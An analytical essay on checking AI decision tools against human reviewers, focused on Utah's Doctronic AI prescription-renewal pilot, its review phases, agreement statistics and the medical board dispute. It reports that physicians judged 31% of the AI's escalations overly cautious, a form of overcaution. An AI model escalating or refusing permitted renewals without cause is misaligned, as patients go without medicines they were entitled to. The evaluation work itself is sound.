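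Ending review also removes the evidence that would reveal these changes, since there are no more operator decisions to compare. Amoei and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep sampling cases from everyday practice, have experts determine the right answers, and give named people the power to pause the tool. They also advise that, before buying a tool, hospitals secure the right to run silent trials and access its logs. A company could similarly have experts judge a random 1% of an autonomous agent's decisions, and extend the agent's autonomy to a small share of cases first.

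### When the checks are worth the cost

Independent checks can take a lot of expert time. Zeltzer and colleagues' reviewers spent about 20 minutes on a case, and at least two of them judged each of the 284 cases. At that rate, the reviews would have taken about 230 hours of physicians' time, not counting meetings to resolve differences.

Some tasks have no reference standard. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical method for judging whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one right answer or answers that vary with the person. If the answers vary, experts can still rate whether each decision is acceptable. In the urgent care study, reviewers gave the AI and the physician equal scores in 67.9% of visits, though the two had agreed in only 56.8%. So in at least 11% of visits, the two made different decisions that the reviewers scored equally.

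Estimates of accuracy made without a reference standard depend on what the statistical model assumes about shared errors, so the FDA recommends reporting results under several models. If those results differ too much to support a decision, the company has no good evidence of the AI's accuracy and should limit what the AI can do.

Low-stakes, reversible actions may not justify these checks, provided somebody will notice the mistakes. If an assistant files an email in the wrong folder, the user can move it, and a week of expert review would cost far more than the mistakes. But some mistakes are likely to go unnoticed. A customer will probably complain about a missing refund but probably won't report one given by mistake.

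Whether the review is worth doing also depends on volume. In the example with 1,000 requests, reviewing only the disagreements missed 50 of the AI's errors. At \$20 each, those errors cost \$1,000 per 1,000 requests. Reviewing 240 cases at ten minutes each takes 40 hours, or \$1,200 at \$30 an hour. Suppose the company thinks there is a one in ten chance that its AI has a problem of this size, and that it could fix the problem if it knew. The review would then pay for itself after 12,000 requests. An office that handles 100 requests a month would take ten years to reach that number, so it can sensibly skip the review. An AI that handles 10,000 a day would reach it on the second day.

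A small office can still run a smaller check. It can pick 30 cases at random where the AI and the operator agreed, and have someone work out the right answers from the policy and the original records. This takes about five hours. If shared errors are as common as in the example, the check has about an 80% chance of finding at least one.

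## Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI to renew their prescriptions. Physicians check its decisions for now, but Doctronic, the company that built it, wants it to renew most prescriptions alone. The state allows this in stages, and it measures progress partly by how often physicians agree with the AI.

### Three phases of review

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, Doctronic and two state agencies signed it in October 2025. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

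A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or prescription label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

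| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some of this is well designed. Physicians review every decision in the first two phases, not just those someone has already questioned. Doctronic must also send the state monthly agreement rates, calculated separately for the requests the AI accepts and those it denies.

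The benchmarks for phase one are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, the "physician concordance rate", and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. Later phases add measures such as how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, how satisfied patients are, and how long a renewal takes. The agreement gives no pass mark for any of them. The state's April 2026 letter to its medical board requires "consistent safety" before phase two can begin, but doesn't specify a concordance rate either.

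Without a fixed threshold, the state can avoid rejecting an AI for being right when physicians are wrong, and it can consider how serious the disagreements are. But it could also decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results, and outsiders cannot tell in advance which results would stop the AI from advancing.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The April letter also describes clinician review soon after each prescription goes out. The agreement is the better authority. The article may have attached the figure to the wrong phase, since 10% is the top of the range for phase three. The state can amend the plan in writing, so a later change is also possible. Such a change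 would matter because a 10% sample of 1,000 patients would leave about 900 without routine review.

### The company's benchmark study

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a company study as evidence of the AI's "accuracy". The study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), compared the AI with clinicians in 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits. The AI interviewed each patient by text and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. GPT-4 compared the two notes without being told which was which.

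The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 visits (81%), and at least one of its top four matched in 477 (95.4%). GPT-4 judged the treatment plans compatible in 496 (99.2%).

A physician then reviewed the mismatched diagnoses. The proposal reports only that the AI was better in 36.1% of them. The full results were as follows.

| Physician's verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI's note better | 35 | 36.1% |
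| Clinician's note better | 9 | 9.3% |
| Same diagnosis in different words | 36 | 37.1% |
| Impossible to tell | 17 | 17.5% |

These add up to 97 cases, although 405 matches out of 500 should leave 95. The paper's abstract describes all the cases outside the first two rows as equivalent, but in 17 of them the physician couldn't decide.

The 35 to 9 result is the study's best evidence for the AI. Errors that the AI and the clinicians shared don't affect this comparison, so if the verdicts are right, the AI did better than the clinicians overall. But the physician could recognise the AI's notes by their style, and was partly judging how well each note explained its reasoning. In one case decided in the AI's favour, the clinician had written only "flank pain" and advised ibuprofen, while the AI listed kidney stones and three other possibilities. The clinician may have considered the same possibilities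 without writing them down.

Counting the 36 reworded diagnoses as matches would raise the match rate to about 88%. As in discrepant analysis, this correction can only raise the rate, because the physician didn't look for false matches among the other 400 or so visits. People had checked GPT-4's instructions on a random selection of notes, which offers some protection but doesn't show how often matching diagnoses were correct.

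The clinicians had also received the AI's note before each visit, so they were not blinded to its answer. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the clinicians towards that answer, and that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". Hayat and colleagues all own shares in Doctronic. Their study covered diagnosis in urgent care, which is a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a drug for another three months.

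The paper's appendix prints four pairs of notes, and in three of them the clinician recorded something relevant that the AI's note lacked.

- A woman with a sore throat had a daughter with a recent diagnosis of strep. The clinician decided to treat the woman for strep. The AI, whose note doesn't mention the daughter, put a viral infection first and would have prescribed an antibiotic only after a positive test. GPT-4 still counted the two plans as compatible.
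- A man with acid reflux was taking his medicine only when he felt he needed it. The clinician told him to take it daily. The AI's note recorded no recent changes to the medicine and suggested considering a higher dose.
- A woman with thrush, a fungal infection, had taken an antibiotic the week before. The AI's note listed three other medicines and no recent changes.

Four examples can't show how often this happens, and the AI may take better histories now than it did in March 2025. But anyone who judged these cases from the AI's notes alone would have missed all three facts.

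### Five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

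If physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the overly cautious cases, every 100 requests divide like this:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

Overall agreement is therefore

$$0.72 \times 0.91 + 0.28 \times 0.69 \approx 0.85$$

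and kappa is about 0.61. Neither figure distinguishes between the two kinds of disagreement, which have very different consequences. An unnecessary escalation costs a physician some time and may delay the patient's medicine. An unjustified renewal could harm the patient, and in phase three it would usually go out with no physician looking at it.

The second column of the table is more useful for judging that risk. Physicians would have held back about 26 of every 100 requests, and the AI recommended renewing 6.5 of those, or a quarter. That is less reassuring than the 91% figure from the same data. It doesn't mean a quarter of those patients would have been harmed, since the physician may have wanted a lab result that would have turned out normal.

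The physicians worked for or with Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. These figures therefore measure how often they approved the recommendation, and seeing it first can inflate that rate. Nobody has published the physicians' own error rate on renewals, so the agreement rate can't be converted into a range for the AI's accuracy.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines where physicians found it overly cautious. Removing all of those escalations and changing nothing else would raise overall agreement from 85% to about 94%. But some of those escalations may have been right, and then the AI would be learning the reviewers' mistakes. With a looser threshold, the AI would probably also approve some requests that it now rightly escalates. The state seems aware of this risk, and described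 overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome".

### How a second reviewer raised agreement to 97%

When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one physician thought renewal was appropriate.

As with discrepant analysis, this way of counting can only raise the AI's agreement rate, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had not accepted. The rate rose from 91% to 97%, so the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of those cases. Deciding them by coin toss would have raised the rate to 95.5%.

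If one physician asks for more information and another usually finds the request unnecessary, some of the 9% were matters of judgement, and it would be unfair to count them all as the AI's errors. But physicians who differ that often on disputed cases may also differ on some of the cases the first physician accepted. If the second physician had reviewed those too and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have endorsed only about 86% of the AI's recommendations. Doctronic could find the actual figure by giving second reviewers a random sample of accepted renewals mixed in with the disputed ones.

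### How little 250 patients can show

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one covers 250 patients, and the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch. Some patients renewed more than one prescription, so there could be more requests than patients.

If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended renewal in about 180 of them, and 91% agreement on 180 cases is compatible with a long-run rate of about 86% to 94%. That is precise enough for an average but of little use for judging individual drugs, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is about 1.3 patients per drug. Most requests will have been for common medicines, so the trial probably included very few patients on many of the other drugs and none on some.

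A mistaken renewal would be much more dangerous for some of the drugs than for others. The list includes vitamin D and a laxative, but also blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. An agreement rate that pools all the drugs is very weak evidence about renewals of blood thinners or flecainide.

The safety record has the same limits. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where the AI and physicians disagreed as no higher than "minor-to-moderate". This is reassuring about phase one, but a physician had to authorise every prescription, so the record reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physicians. Even if all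 250 patients got through phase one without a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 patients. The company's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

### What the reviewers could not see

Physicians in the pilot judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. They could ask for more, as they did in 9% of the recommended renewals, but only if they noticed that something was missing.

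In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed information that a full health record may contain but a dispensing record doesn't. The full record may show failing kidneys in a patient who takes metformin for diabetes, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient who takes an antidepressant. It may also show that a hospital recently stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data.

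Suppose that has happened, and the patient doesn't mention it. The AI recommends renewal, the physician reads the same file and agrees, and the case counts toward the 91%. The Toronto receipts had the same problem, but here a patient's health is at stake. Adding reviewers wouldn't help unless one of them had the hospital's record.

In its defence, the Office argues that ordinary care often relies on no more information than this. Clinicians who cover for colleagues approve queues of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they don't have. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs using only what the pharmacy has on file. Requiring a full record would hold the AI to a higher standard than several existing services and would exclude many people who have no regular doctor. By one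 estimate, 22% of adults in Utah don't have one.

This argument is fair if the question is whether the AI is worse than the care people now get. It also gives a reason not to treat agreement with physicians as proof of safety, because a physician who works through a refill queue without recent lab results may be wrong fairly often. The Office concedes that its comparison is incomplete. Past records matter most in long-term illness, and a pharmacist or an emergency doctor can at least see and talk to the patient.

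The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and record the reason when they decline. It argued that a strict requirement would add little because the list of drugs already excludes those for which a full record would matter most. But in the same memo, the Office proposed removing flecainide from the list, requiring current lab results for three drugs that prevent blood clots, and requiring a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure. The original list therefore included some drugs for which records matter.

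To add the independent check that the pilot lacks, a physician outside the company could review renewals for a random sample of patients who do share their records. The physician would decide from the full record, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Renewals that the physician rejected but the AI and the first reviewer both approved would be possible shared errors. The result might not apply to everyone, because patients who share their records may be healthier or better organised than those who don't, but it would be far more informative than another agreement rate.

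### The dispute with the medical board

In a letter of 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

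The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that the state adopted many of their suggestions. Patients must also see a physician at regular intervals, in person or online. The officials mainly argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician approved every renewal in phase one.

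That is a good answer to concerns about phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when prescriptions go out before a physician has seen them or with no physician review at all. If a system is safe when physicians check everything, that doesn't mean the checks are unnecessary. The officials invited the board to examine the pilot's data with them, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics". Those rates can't show whether the AI and the reviewing physicians had enough information to decide, which is a large part of what the board was asking.

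Monitoring in phase three will be limited. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and gets ten of them seriously wrong. A 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. The reviewer would then have to recognise the mistake from the AI's file.

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, asking it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticised the state's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) but doesn't oppose AI prescribing in principle. He told the Associated Press that it should have to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors, who spend years in training and testing before they get a licence. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the pilot's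 five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors.

There is a serious case for continuing the pilot. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, points to clinician shortages and the cost of getting a renewal, and credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. People who can't get a renewal may stop taking a medicine they need, and an agreement rate doesn't measure that harm. But we don't yet know whether the pilot reduces it. The state acknowledged in its three-month update that the Office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

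### The position in October 2026

In July, Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, according to the latest detailed account, from Fierce Healthcare. By then the state had set up a joint working group with the medical board and begun an independent review of the data. To find errors that the AI and Doctronic's physicians share, the reviewers will need more information than the files those physicians saw.

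ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported on 8 October that Utah had added three AI pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. The acne pilot involves first prescriptions, which Doctronic's agreement rules out. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reported that all three could eventually provide care without human review. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reported that the state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots. Doctronic's agreement was due to expire in late October unless the state granted the one extension allowed, of up to a year.
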